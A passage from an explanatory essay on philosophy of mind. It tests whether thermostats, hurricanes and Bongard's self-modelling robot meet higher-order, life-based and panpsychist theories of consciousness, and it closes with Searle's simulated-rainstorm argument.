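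A thermostat has one reading that controls one switch, so it has no other processes to broadcast the reading to. The atmosphere can broadcast a signal in a loose sense, as when the pressure wave from Krakatoa's 1883 eruption travelled round the Earth several times. But it has no specialised processes that could use the same signal in different ways, and no competition over which signal they would receive.

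Higher-order theories, which the philosopher David Rosenthal did much to develop, hold that a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought or representation of being in that state. Thermostats and storms have no states about their own mental states, so they also fail this test. Bongard's robot comes closer because its program, besides modelling its legs, measures how much the predictions of its candidate models differ and uses the result to choose the next movement. This measurement is information about the robot's models rather than its body. A higher-order theorist could reply that the models aren't mental states, or that the robot would have to represent itself as being unsure.

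In his commentary on Lloyd, Chalmers doubts that these theories explain experience in general. To him, they seem to fit reflective consciousness better, since a dog might see things without being able to think about its own seeing. If he is right, a storm's failure to meet the higher-order condition shows that it can't reflect on experiences, but not whether it has any.

Other theories connect experience with life. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* argues that consciousness is fundamentally feeling, which arises from the regulation of needs such as oxygen, water and warmth. This excludes a thermostat, because it keeps a room warm but doesn't need the warmth itself. The argument is less clear when it traces regulation back to the free energy principle, which it says requires any self-organising system to keep to preferred states. A hurricane does that for a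 week or two. The theory can still exclude the hurricane through its more specific claim that a nervous system monitors the body and usually puts the body's needs ahead of outside events. A hurricane needs warm water, but nothing in it assesses the supply or weighs that need against another.

### Experience in the air and experience in the storm

Panpsychists hold that experience, or some simple forerunner of it, exists throughout nature. This doesn't imply that storms are conscious, because a whole needn't share the experiences of its parts. Chalmers says that if all information comes with experience, it is better to say that a rock contains conscious systems than that the rock is conscious, just as his own experiences don't belong to the office he is sitting in.

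He treats the thermostat differently because it has one obvious set of states, the ones that control the heating and cooling. A hurricane seems more like the rock because it has no such set. We could describe it by its central pressure, its wind speed, its temperature at every height or the position of each cloud, and nothing about the storm makes one of these descriptions the right one.

William James described the general difficulty in 1890. Suppose twelve people each think of one word from a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand together, none of them is thinking of the whole sentence, and it would be odd to say that the group is. Similarly, even if every molecule in a hurricane had some slight experience, we would need a further principle to get from those experiences to one belonging to the hurricane. Panpsychism alone doesn't supply such a principle, though Tononi's exclusion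 rule is one. And if a storm did have its own experience, it could still be like Chalmers's thermostat, which feels something but has no idea of itself.

### Searle's simulated rain

Searle also wrote about storms in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, but his argument was about computers and has no bearing on whether a real storm could have a mind. He said that nobody expects a simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched, and he saw no better reason to expect a simulation of thinking to think. His critics reply that some simulations do produce what they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, so Searle needs to show that thinking is more like rain than like addition.

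Both comparisons apply to the robot. The body in its model only simulates walking, just as simulated rain only simulates falling, and the metal legs have to do the actual moving. But the model's prediction of where the robot will end up is a real prediction, just as a simulated calculator's sum is a real sum. To tell whether simulating a body could ever amount to feeling that one has a body, we would need to know whether experience is more like rain or more like a sum.
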